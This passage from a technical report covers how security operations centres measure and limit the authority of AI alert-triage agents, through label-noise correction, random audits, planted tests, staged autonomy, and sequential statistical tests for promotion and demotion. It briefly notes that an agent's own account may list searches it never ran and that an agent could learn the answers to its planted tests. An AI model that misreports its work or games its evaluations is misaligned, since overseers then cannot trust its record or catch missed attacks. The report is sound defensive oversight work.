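Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, a is 0.20, b is 0.01, and the agent dismisses an alert. The corrected loss is 0.99 / 0.79 = 1.253 if analysts escalated the alert, and −0.01 / 0.79 = −0.013 if they dismissed it. For real attacks, which analysts escalate 80% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.80 × 1.253 − 0.20 × 0.013 = 1. For harmless alerts, it is 0. These averages equal the losses the agent would have received with perfect labels.

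The correction holds only on average, and the corrected losses vary more from alert to alert, so training takes more data. One term in Natarajan and colleagues' error bound can grow by a factor of 2 / (1 − a − b), or about 2.5 here. They tested the method on labels they had flipped themselves at set rates. On one synthetic dataset, accuracy stayed above 88% with 40% of the labels flipped.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) identifies the need to know the error rates as the bottleneck in practice. Natarajan and colleagues suggest choosing the rates that work best in validation. But if the SOC validates against the same flawed dispositions, it may choose the rates that best copy its analysts, including their mistakes. It needs at least some alerts with reliable dispositions to validate against.

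The method also assumes that every attack is equally likely to receive a wrong label. Natarajan and colleagues describe a simpler version that gives more weight to mistakes on escalated alerts. With the example's error rates, an agent trained this way would escalate any recognisable kind of alert that analysts escalated more than 40.5% of the time, instead of 50%. Analysts escalated 40% of the attacks that used the misjudged technique, so the agent would still dismiss all 30.

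### Searching for mislabelled alerts

Confident learning is a method for finding individual labels that are likely wrong, so that people can check them or a program can remove them before training. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a version in which a model predicts the probability of each class for every example, without having trained on that example. The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class on examples with that label. The software counts an example as a likely error if its predicted probability reaches the threshold for a different class but not for the class it is labeled with.

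Suppose a model gives alerts labelled as attacks an average attack probability of 0.35, and alerts labelled harmless an average harmless probability of 0.98. An alert labelled harmless has an attack probability of 0.40 and a harmless probability of 0.60. It is still more likely to be harmless according to the model, but the software flags it because 0.40 is above the attack average and 0.60 is below the harmless average. Separate thresholds for each class are meant to make the method work when one class is rare.

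The method did poorly in a security test where positives were very rare. Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, tried to predict which source files of the Firefox browser contained vulnerabilities. Their data covered 22 releases and 443 reported vulnerabilities. By searching later fixes and bug reports, they found another 1,815 that developers had fixed without announcing or had not yet discovered. A file with one of these would ordinarily be labelled "not vulnerable", much as a missed attack is labelled "benign".

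Confident learning found only 11.3% of the known mislabelled files, and only 4.1% of the files it flagged were among them. A person would have had to check about 24 flagged files to find one known mistake. When Croft and colleagues removed the flagged files and retrained, recall fell:

| Training method | Recall on later releases | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as recorded | 0.578 | 0.027 |
| Confident learning, flagged files removed | 0.534 | 0.030 |
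| Two-stage learning | 0.665 | 0.030 |
| Labels with the known errors corrected | 0.730 | 0.100 |

The two-stage method did best. It first picked out the files that looked least like the known vulnerable ones and treated them as reliably safe. It then trained a classifier on both groups and used it to relabel the rest. Croft and colleagues report that some methods raised recall by an average of 18.8% in relative terms. The table shows a relative gain of 15.1% for the two-stage method, or about nine percentage points, which leaves its recall below the result with cleaner labels. Precision was about 3% for every automatic method, though some apparent false alarms may be vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

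Croft and colleagues attribute the difficulties partly to class imbalance. Models give rare classes low probabilities, so correct labels for rare cases can look like errors. The label errors also clustered in certain types of vulnerability and parts of the code, whereas confident learning assumes that they depend only on the true class. Both problems are likely in triage. Croft and colleagues looked for errors only among the "not vulnerable" labels, because they could verify the vulnerable ones. Similarly, a SOC should never let software delete a confirmed attack from the training data just because its label looks unlikely.

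Rare classes remain a problem in newer work. In *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) sorted Android malware into families. The family labels were often wrong because attackers had disguised the code. In their experiments, automatic relabelling made more mistakes on rare families when the classes were imbalanced. Their system, RoMaC, therefore gives its own guesses about rare families very little weight and combines models that favour rare and common families to different degrees. With 30% of samples disguised, its average F1 was 0.803 across all families but 0.672 on the rare ones. With 70% disguised, the overall average fell to 0.528, which was still better than the methods they compared it with.

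No detector is clearly best outside security either. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared detectors on image and tabular data. In most of their tests, the best design averaged a model's predictions over the course of training, including predictions on the examples it had trained on, whereas confident learning uses predictions on held-out examples. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in a common image collection did not match those that people recognised. A SOC would do better to use such a detector to choose alerts for a second review than to let it change labels.

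### Random audits of auto-closed alerts

All of these methods need labels, but alerts that the agent closes by itself have none. In a random audit, people judge a sample of those alerts. Suppose an agent closes 9,000 alerts, and analysts audit 300 of them and find one missed attack. The best estimate is that 30 of the 9,000 were missed attacks.

That estimate is very uncertain. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.0084% to 1.84%. If the true rate were at the upper limit, a sample of 300 would contain at most one missed attack only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower limit, the sample would contain at least one only 2.5% of the time. Across 9,000 closures, that is roughly 1 to 166 missed attacks. If the agent also escalated 70 attacks, its recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

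Even if the sample contained no missed attacks, the interval would still run from 0 to about 110. If nine of the 9,000 closures were missed attacks, a sample of 300 would contain none about three times in four. Reviewing 300 alerts at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, so a team will usually have to combine results over several weeks. It can do so only while the agent and the mix of alerts stay much the same.

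A team can make better use of its auditing hours by checking a larger share of risky closures, such as those involving programs new to the network, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose the team audits 200 of the 1,000 closures that involve new programs and 100 of the other 8,000. Each missed attack it finds in the first group represents about five, and each one it finds in the second represents about 80. The team should still audit some closures of every kind, because a group it never samples could contain any number of missed attacks.

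The interval accounts for sampling error but not for auditors' mistakes. If auditors recognise only 40% of the attacks in the sample, the true number of missed attacks is likely to be about two and a half times the estimate. Auditors also need to work without knowing the agent's verdicts. A queue of only auto-closed alerts reveals those verdicts, but mixing in alerts that the agent escalated would hide them. The guidelines recommend daily checks of both kinds of alert but do not require reviewers to work blind.

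The audit results can serve as labels for training the next version of the agent. Chen and colleagues treat a single missed attack as a reason to relearn. Alerts that the team audited because they looked risky don't represent the whole queue, so training should apply the same weighting to them.

### Planted test cases

Real attacks are rare, so reviewers spend most of their audit time on harmless alerts. A team can instead plant alerts whose answers it already knows. It can replay recorded attacks, as Kersten and colleagues did with their interns, or have testers carry out harmless versions of real techniques. If the agent escalates 47 of 50 planted attacks, its measured recall is 94%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 99%. Reviewers would have to check thousands of randomly chosen alerts to find 50 real attacks.

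The team can use the same cases to test analysts. If it plants both attacks and harmless alerts in their queue, it can directly estimate the error rates a and b, which are required to compute the corrected loss. It can also attach a wrong AI verdict to a planted attack and check whether reviewers overrule it, as Bono did in his trial.

Planted cases measure performance only on the techniques the team thought to include. An agent could catch all 50 and still miss a new technique every time, so planted cases do not replace a random audit. The cases must also look real, because analysts and agents may recognise a test if the replayed logs contain old dates or the names of machines that do not exist.

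Creating and running the cases takes work. Someone has to keep the answers secret and make sure nobody shuts down a real server in response. The software must also keep planted alerts out of the case history and the training data. Otherwise, the agent may learn the answers to its own test, or the closure note "authorised test" may become a precedent for dismissing a real attack.

### Tracing and withdrawing a bad lesson

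When a check reveals a wrong disposition, the team has to correct the record, then find out what the agent learned from it and which alerts the agent closed as a result. Tracing these effects is much easier if the software has logged, for every verdict, which past cases the agent retrieved and which versions of the instructions and model it used.

If feedback is stored as cases, the team should mark the bad case so that the software stops retrieving it, then search the log for later verdicts that used it. In the earlier example, one wrong dismissal led to nine more. Deleting only the first would leave the other nine as precedents for the same mistake, so the team has to withdraw those too and reopen the alerts. The team should also check any summaries or rules that an LLM wrote from these cases.

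Microsoft's feedback page provides part of this trail by listing each lesson's date and the alert and incident it came from. Rejected lessons stay on the page for auditing. Rejecting a lesson stops the agent from using it in future decisions, but the team still has to find and reopen the emails the agent has already cleared. The lesson's date narrows that search. Removing the agent deletes all its feedback, so a team that may later need to trace a mistake should copy the list first.

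When an agent learns through rewritten instructions, the team can compare saved versions to find the revision that introduced the bad rule. Editing the rule is quick, but the next search may produce it again if the wrong disposition stays in the learning set. The team should therefore also correct the disposition and rerun the edited instructions on confirmed attacks and planted cases.

If a flawed label was used to retrain the model's weights, the team should correct it and any similar mistakes, then retrain from a version of the model that was never trained on them. Continuing to train the current model on the corrected label may weaken the flawed label's effect without removing it. Until the new model is ready, the team can send alerts of the affected kind to people. It can then run the old and new models on every alert the agent closed while the flawed label was affecting its decisions,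 and reopen those the new model would escalate.

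## Granting authority in stages as evidence accumulates

No set of checks finds every flawed lesson, so a SOC also needs to limit the harm an agent can do while some remain. The usual proposal is a trial period, in which the agent starts with no authority and gains it gradually as its record grows. It is hard to decide how long that record must be, because attacks are rare and several weeks of good results may include hardly any.

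### From shadow mode to wider action

Published schemes use different names and numbers of stages, but they can be combined into one sequence:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Give verdicts that have no effect | Triage every alert without seeing the verdicts |
| Recommendation | Propose a disposition or an action | Approve or reject each proposal |
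| Narrow auto-closure | Close alerts in a few chosen classes | Triage the rest and audit a sample of the closures |
| Reversible action | Take steps that staff can quickly undo, such as isolating a laptop | Handle exceptions and undo mistakes |
| Wider action | Act alone across most of a workflow | Set limits and audit afterwards |

In shadow mode, the software gives the agent each live alert but stores its verdict where analysts cannot see it. The analysts triage the same alerts as usual, and the team compares the answers. This saves no work, but the analysts' dispositions are free of the automation bias seen in Bono's phishing trial. The agent must give its verdict before the analyst closes the alert, because an agent that looks up past cases could otherwise find the analyst's answer in the case history.

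*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that evidence for promotion come from sources the agent doesn't control, or at least be confirmed by them. Such sources include protected logs, hidden tests and human review. The team should not rely on the agent's own account of its work, because it may list a search that the agent never ran. A protected log would show that the search didn't happen.

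*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that if reviewers catch and reject an agent's bad proposals, a run without failures may reflect the reviewers' skill rather than the agent's. Suppose an agent proposes dismissing 10% of attacks, and analysts catch four-fifths of those mistakes. The SOC then misses 2% of attacks, but would miss 10% without review. The team should therefore judge the agent by its original proposals, including those that analysts overruled.

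An agent's authority to close alerts can differ from one task to another. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) attaches each level of authority to a skill instead of to the whole agent, so a sales agent may assess potential customers alone but only draft contract terms. A SOC could similarly let an agent close alerts about scheduled vulnerability scans while keeping it in shadow mode for alerts about stolen credentials. Scan alerts are a good place to start because the agent can check each alert's source and time against the scan schedule. All 12 analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' test made the right decision about such an alert. The agent's authority should cover only the scanner's normal behaviour, because an intruder who took over the scanner would also benefit from having its alerts closed.

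Before an agent acts on its own, the team needs a way to reverse its mistakes. Mitiga's *Autonomy Is Earned, Not Installed* (2026), a post from a security vendor, advises teams to find out how fast they could undo a wrong action and who would be called. If the answer is unclear, the agent should only recommend actions. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of Sophos described precautions that can start before an investigation ends, such as stopping a user from opening more sessions. These may interrupt legitimate work, but some organisations prefer a short interruption to leaving a possible attack unchecked.

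### Recording grants in the Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which he summarises for the training organisation SANS, is a table for recording these decisions. Each row covers one workflow. It lists what the agent may do, who is accountable, where a person can intervene, what risk remains, which events reopen the decision and when the grant expires. Zeltser divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each class one of five levels of autonomy:

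- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends, and a person acts.
- Supervised: the AI acts after a person approves each action.
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

An agent that removes phishing emails could read mailboxes on its own but need approval for each deletion. If it quarantines suspicious emails instead of deleting them, staff can restore any removed by mistake. The team can then let the agent handle routine removals alone.

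Each row also states what would justify more authority or less. In Zeltser's example for isolating infected computers, an analyst initially approves every isolation. Accurate isolations throughout a quarter would justify letting the agent act alone, but only on high-confidence detections and for at most five workstations per incident. Two false isolations in a quarter would justify keeping or restoring the approval step.

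Every grant has an expiry date, so an agent cannot keep its authority just because nobody reviewed it. After that date, any level above Supervised drops to Supervised until the accountable person renews the grant based on the agent's recent record. A significant change to the model reopens the decision sooner, because the agent earned its authority under the old model.

Zeltser's example measures the record in time, which can be misleading. A quarter with 300 accurate isolations is good evidence, but ten would provide little, since *Scan the Skill* calculates that ten successes in a row cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

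The matrix also needs care when the action is closing an alert. Closing an alert counts as writing, since the agent can reopen it in the same system, and it looks less drastic than isolating a machine. But Zeltser advises letting the AI act alone only where people can undo a mistake before the damage spreads. The owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will probably complain within minutes, while nobody has a reason to reopen a wrongly closed alert. A clean record of isolations is therefore better evidence than an equally long clean record of closures.

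### Where the comparison with a new employee breaks down

Practitioners often compare an agent with a new employee. Mitiga calls it an "employee on probation", who starts with limited work and gains authority as reviewers see good judgement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) names its four levels Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. The comparison supports some sensible habits, such as limiting early access and recording every decision.

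Comparing an agent to a human analyst is less helpful for estimating the harm from a single mistake. At 15 minutes per alert, an analyst handles about 32 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If that analyst wrongly thinks JA3 alerts are never interesting, colleagues on other shifts may still treat them differently. An agent with the same rule will dismiss every JA3 alert it receives, possibly thousands, before anyone notices.

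An agent's competence can change overnight if the provider replaces its model, whereas an employee's changes slowly. The new model may do better overall but miss attacks that the old one caught. To address this risk in coding agents, *Soei* (2026) proposes replaying a fixed set of tests and automatically demoting the agent if a measure worsens past its threshold. A SOC could run the old and new versions on the same stored attacks and examine every verdict that changed. This takes hours instead of months, but it only covers techniques that the team has already collected.

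Learning from feedback creates the same problem even when the model doesn't change. A new lesson, a rewritten skill or a retrained classifier can alter verdicts on many alerts. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, counts a claim as supported only for the versions, population, period and conditions that the evidence covers. By that standard, a trial of last month's skill provides little evidence about a version rewritten since then.

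The team could freeze an agent's lessons during a trial, but it would then be testing a version it plans to replace. Letting the agent keep learning would test the whole process, including how analysts' feedback changes the agent. That is closer to real use, but an average over the trial can hide a recent decline. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the agent for the trial and replay confirmed attacks after each later change.

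### How much autonomy SOCs allow

Infosecurity Magazine reports on a November 2026 survey of 534 security and IT leaders by the vendor Strike48. Of the respondents, 74% had deployed agents in their SOC, but only 30% allowed them high or full autonomy. Another 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 47% had people carry out or approve the actions. Respondents' most common condition for trusting autonomous agents was proven accuracy in their own environment over time (57%), followed by a full audit trail (53%), technical limits that the agent cannot exceed (46%), a precisely defined scope (44%) and a reliable way to undo actions (40%).

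The apparent sharp rise from 36% in May to 74% comes from two surveys that may not be comparable. Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) covered only 100 leaders, and its 36% referred to organisations with agents in production for a single use case. In that survey, 84% agreed that agents should handle tier-1 work, yet only 22% were ready to fully automate even its most basic tasks.

Other vendors report less autonomy. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, no respondent allowed AI full unsupervised autonomy. 44% let it recommend actions for people to carry out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions, 13% also allowed medium-risk ones, and 13% limited it to read-only triage. In a Darktrace survey, 14% let AI act independently and 70% required human approval. Executives were more likely than other staff to say their AI had high autonomy, so surveys of leaders may overstate agents'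 actual autonomy.

Adoption figures vary even more. The security company Flashpoint found that only 25% of teams actively used agentic AI for defence, while another 20% were running closed pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. Some of the gap between 25% and 74% probably comes from who answered and what counted as an agent in each survey. Vendors have a commercial interest in these results, and none of the figures measures whether the authority given to agents was justified.

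Many organisations seem to adopt AI without a formal process. Foresite's *As Enterprises Rush to Autonomous Security* (2026) cites research by the analyst firm Omdia in which 52% of organisations with SOCs deployed agentic AI, but only 25% formally assessed every investment in it. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

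### How much evidence a trial supplies

"Proven accuracy", the condition Strike48's respondents chose most often, is a poor basis for promoting a triage agent. If 1% of alerts are real threats, an agent that closes every alert is 99% accurate. The Cloud Security Alliance requires accuracy above 95% for promotion to Senior and above 99% for Principal, so this agent would meet the first requirement and narrowly miss the second. If 0.5% of alerts were real threats, it would meet both.

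The framework also requires eight weeks without a critical incident before promotion to Principal. A missed attack is recorded as an incident only when somebody discovers it, and investigations at the supercomputing centre described earlier took 53 days on average. The agent might therefore be promoted before the SOC learned of its mistake. The framework also requires adversarial testing at this level, which offers better protection because even a few test attacks would expose an agent that closes everything.

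Some schemes require very little evidence. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) requires agents that help deploy software to reach 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations, then 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions, and finally 95% success over 100 deployments with no policy violations. If a SOC used the same thresholds for alerts, 180 in total, and 1% of alerts were attacks, there would be a 16% chance that the agent was never tested on an attack.

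A trial of triage should therefore count attacks. If an agent's true miss rate is m, its chance of catching n attacks in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that a perfect record cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For small miss rates, the answer is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

| Attacks, all caught | 95% upper bound on miss rate | Alerts needed at a 1% base rate |
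|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 29 | 10% | 2,900 |
| 72 | 4.1% | 7,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 299,500 |

The time it takes to reach 30,000 alerts depends on how many arrive each day. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) gives an average of 4,330 a day, which would take about a week. At 500 a day it would take 60 days, and at 50 a day, 600 days. These times assume that people triage every alert. If they investigate only 37%, as in Crogl's survey, the other 63% have no dispositions to compare with the agent's verdicts.

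They also assume that the team tests the whole queue at once. If the team wants to let the agent close only one class of alert, and that class makes up 2% of 4,330 daily alerts, collecting 30,000 alerts from it takes almost a year. Bugal recommends paying particular attention to an agent's decisions in the first 90 to 180 days. At a 1% base rate, a queue of 500 alerts a day would contain about 450 attacks over 90 days, but a queue of 50 a day would contain only 45. Setting a fixed number of days therefore can't replace requiring a minimum number of attacks.

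REFINE's results include several perfect scores based on few attacks. The skills it produced caught all eight NTLM-Hash threats in the learning set, but their true miss rate could still be as high as 31%. Even that bound would be valid only if the attacks were new, and Chen and colleagues used these eight to write and select the skills. On Host-Process, catching all of 40 new threats would give an upper bound of 7%, but the skills that caught every threat in the learning set missed 19% of later ones.

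The later alerts give fairer bounds of about 15% for NTLM-Hash, with all 19 threats caught, and 45% for PROC2_HEYE, with all five caught. The three repeated runs don't lower these bounds because they all used the same attacks.

A good agent will often fail a strict trial. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of catching 300 attacks in a row. *R-BED* labels a result "unresolved" when its upper bound is above the threshold, and stresses that this doesn't mean the system is safe. It also requires the team to set the threshold before the test. Otherwise, a manager who hoped for 1% but got 4% might decide afterwards that 4% was good enough.

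An agent that passes can still miss attacks. If its true miss rate is 1%, it will miss three of the next 300 attacks on average, and it has a 95% chance of missing at least one.

### Why repeated checks need a sequential rule

A team will usually look at the results before a trial ends, and this can make a poor agent appear acceptable. Suppose the team wants to rule out a 5% miss rate. It could require the agent to catch 59 attacks in a row, because an agent that misses 5% has only a 4.8% chance of doing so. But if the team starts another batch of 59 whenever the agent misses one, an agent that misses 5% has a 39% chance of producing at least one perfect batch in ten.

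Restarting the count after every miss has the same flaw. An agent that misses 5% of attacks will eventually catch 59 in a row, after about 390 attacks on average.

A sequential test accounts for repeated checks in advance, so the team can check after every attack. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for industrial quality control. The team chooses an acceptable miss rate, here 1%, and an unacceptable one, here 5%. It also chooses the error rate it will tolerate in each direction, here about 5%.

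The test tracks how many times more likely the record is under a 5% miss rate than under a 1% miss rate. This ratio starts at 1.

- Each caught attack multiplies the ratio by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96.
- Each missed attack multiplies it by 0.05 / 0.01, or 5.
- The team promotes the agent if the ratio falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053.
- The agent fails the trial if the ratio rises to 0.95 / 0.05, or 19.

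An agent that misses no attacks is promoted after 72. Each miss multiplies the ratio by 5, which takes about 39 catches to cancel. The team can therefore keep a score, adding one point for each catch and subtracting 39 for each miss. The agent passes at +72 and fails at −72. With one miss, it passes after 112 attacks. It fails if it misses two of the first eight attacks or three of the first 48.

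The test would need about 110 attacks on average to reach a decision on an agent with a true miss rate of 1%. At a 1% base rate, that is 11,000 alerts, far fewer than the 30,000 in the earlier calculation. The sequential test is shorter mainly because passing it supports a weaker conclusion. Catching 72 attacks in a row rules out a miss rate above about 4%, but not one of 2% or 3%. An agent that misses 2.5% of attacks has a roughly even chance of passing. A SOC that can't accept 2.5% would need to choose a lower unacceptable rate and expect a longer trial.

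### What these bounds do not cover

Both calculations use only the attacks that reviewers recognised. If analysts recognise 80% of attacks and the agent has learned their blind spots, it can catch all 300 attacks that they identify in a trial and miss another 75. Its true miss rate is then 20%, although the calculated upper bound is 1%. A longer trial would not help, because the unrecognised attacks would still not enter the count. Planted attacks and later incident investigations can reveal part of this gap.

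The formulas also treat each attack as a separate test. If one phishing campaign produces 300 nearly identical alerts, catching all of them is closer to one success than to 300. The web-scanning alerts that dominate Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark have the same problem. A team should count alerts from the same incident once, even though this makes the trial longer.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical certificates for the risk that an agent completes a multi-step task. It similarly warns that these certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the result. In triage, one such assumption is that future attacks will resemble those in the trial.

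A good overall result can hide weak evidence about particular kinds of attack. Suppose an agent catches all 290 phishing attacks and all ten credential thefts in a test. The upper bound on its miss rate is 1% for all 300 attacks, but 26% for credential theft alone. The agent's authority to close alerts about credential theft should depend on the 26% bound.

Some attack types are so rare that an agent may never earn that authority from live alerts. If a type occurs once a month, collecting 72 examples takes six years and collecting 300 takes 25. The provider will almost certainly replace the model before then, and attackers will change their methods. Testers can reach those numbers much sooner by planting attacks, but only for the variants they include. Where a rare type produces few alerts, people can keep reviewing all of them with little effort.

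The decision is harder when real attacks are rare among many harmless alerts. Suppose a class has 20,000 alerts a year, one of them a real attack. Reviewing them all takes 5,000 hours at 15 minutes each. If the agent missed 30% of attacks in this class, it would miss one about every three years. A manager might reasonably accept that risk for unwanted advertising software but not for theft of an administrator's password. The manager should record this as a deliberate decision to accept a risk, because the agent would not have proved its reliability on that class.

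### Withdrawing authority

Several schemes make it easier to remove authority than to grant it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence and a person's recorded authorisation before an agent gains autonomy in a skill, but reduces that autonomy automatically if quality falls. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers network operations, limits failures within a given period for each category of incident. An agent that exceeds the limit moves to a lower level of autonomy for that category. If failures rise sharply across all categories, the whole system can return to giving advice only.

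This difference makes sense because an unnecessary demotion mainly wastes analysts' time, while a late one can leave intruders in place. But an automatic rule can react only to recorded failures. After auto-closure begins, most missed attacks have no label, so the rule depends on audits and planted tests.

A team also needs a different statistical test after promotion, because the sequential test ends once it reaches a decision. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can continue indefinitely. With the same two miss rates as before, its score starts at zero, rises 39 points for each miss and falls one point for each catch. The score never falls below zero, so a long good record can't hide a recent decline.

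If the team demotes the agent at 72 points, it will mistakenly demote an agent that still misses only 1% of attacks about once every 1,060 attacks. It will demote one whose miss rate has risen to 5% after an average of about 60 attacks, or six weeks at ten planted attacks a week. Chen and colleagues' rule of starting a new round of learning after any missed attack reacts faster, but an agent with a 1% miss rate would trigger it about once every 100 attacks.

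Six weeks is too long to wait after a major update or a serious missed attack. The team can immediately return the agent to only making recommendations, then restore its authority if further tests find no problem. Zeltser's matrix allows this because an event can trigger a review of the agent's authority before a statistical result is available.

### The case for faster and slower delegation

People who favour faster delegation point out that many alerts are never investigated. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports on Prophet Security's survey of 250 professionals, whose organisations left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Of those surveyed, 60% said that such an alert had later become a material security incident, and 40% said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they lacked the staff to investigate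 the resulting alerts. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* cites Dropzone AI's figure of 55% uninvestigated, and Crogl's survey implies 63%. Prophet, Dropzone and Crogl all sell AI for SOCs, and the wide range suggests their surveys measured different things, but even 28% would be a serious gap.

If an agent doesn't investigate these alerts, nobody will. The simplest agent in Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark missed 40.4% of attack alerts, but it could still flag more than half of the attacks in a queue that nobody reads. It wouldn't need authority to close alerts, because it could investigate them in read-only mode and escalate the suspicious ones. Dropzone's vice-president told ITPro that its agents work this way, with no permission to change anything in the customer's environment. Uninvestigated alerts are therefore a strong reason to deploy agents quickly but a weaker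 reason to let them close alerts.

One argument for auto-closure is that it frees analysts to read alerts that would otherwise go unread. Suppose an agent takes over 1,000 routine alerts containing one attack, and analysts use the time to investigate 1,000 neglected alerts containing ten. If the agent misses its one attack but the analysts find at least two of the ten, the SOC still catches more attacks overall. This benefit disappears if managers use the saved time to reduce the number of analysts.

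Attackers' speed is the other main argument. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, by an author from the AI security company Exaforce, cites an attack on Asia-Pacific government agencies in which one operator ran several AI agents at once. If an intruder can move between machines in minutes, waiting until morning for an analyst's approval may defeat the purpose of detection. This argument best supports fast, reversible containment, such as isolating a workstation. Closing alerts faster doesn't slow an intruder, though a shorter queue may help analysts reach a real attack sooner.

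The same article describes a customer, Invisible Technologies, that cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the equivalent of more than six full-time employees each month. These savings are useful, but the article gives no miss rate, so a team that widened an agent's authority because of them would not know how many attacks the agent missed.

Demanding a 1% miss rate may also be unreasonable when people do much worse. In Kersten and colleagues' study, interns without the structured process dismissed 34% of attack alerts. If a SOC's own analysts miss 20%, an agent that misses 5% would be an improvement, and a trial with as few as 29 attacks could show that it misses less than 10%. But the team must measure both rates on the same attacks, preferably planted ones whose answers it knows. It should also check whether the agent's misses cluster in one technique, since an intruder who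 discovered that weakness could use it repeatedly.

The case for slower delegation is that wrong closures are hard to detect and can affect what the agent learns next. Extra weeks in shadow mode add little work for analysts, who were already triaging those alerts. The extra weeks also give the team a record of attacks that it can replay whenever the agent changes.

A SOC can grant an agent different kinds of authority at different speeds. It can let the agent investigate unread alerts almost immediately, since this requires only read access and people still make the decisions. It can allow a few reversible containment steps after a short trial, because users will report many of the mistakes. It should wait longer to let the agent close alerts, and should grant that authority one class of alert at a time, after the agent has encountered enough of the kinds of attack that class could hide.
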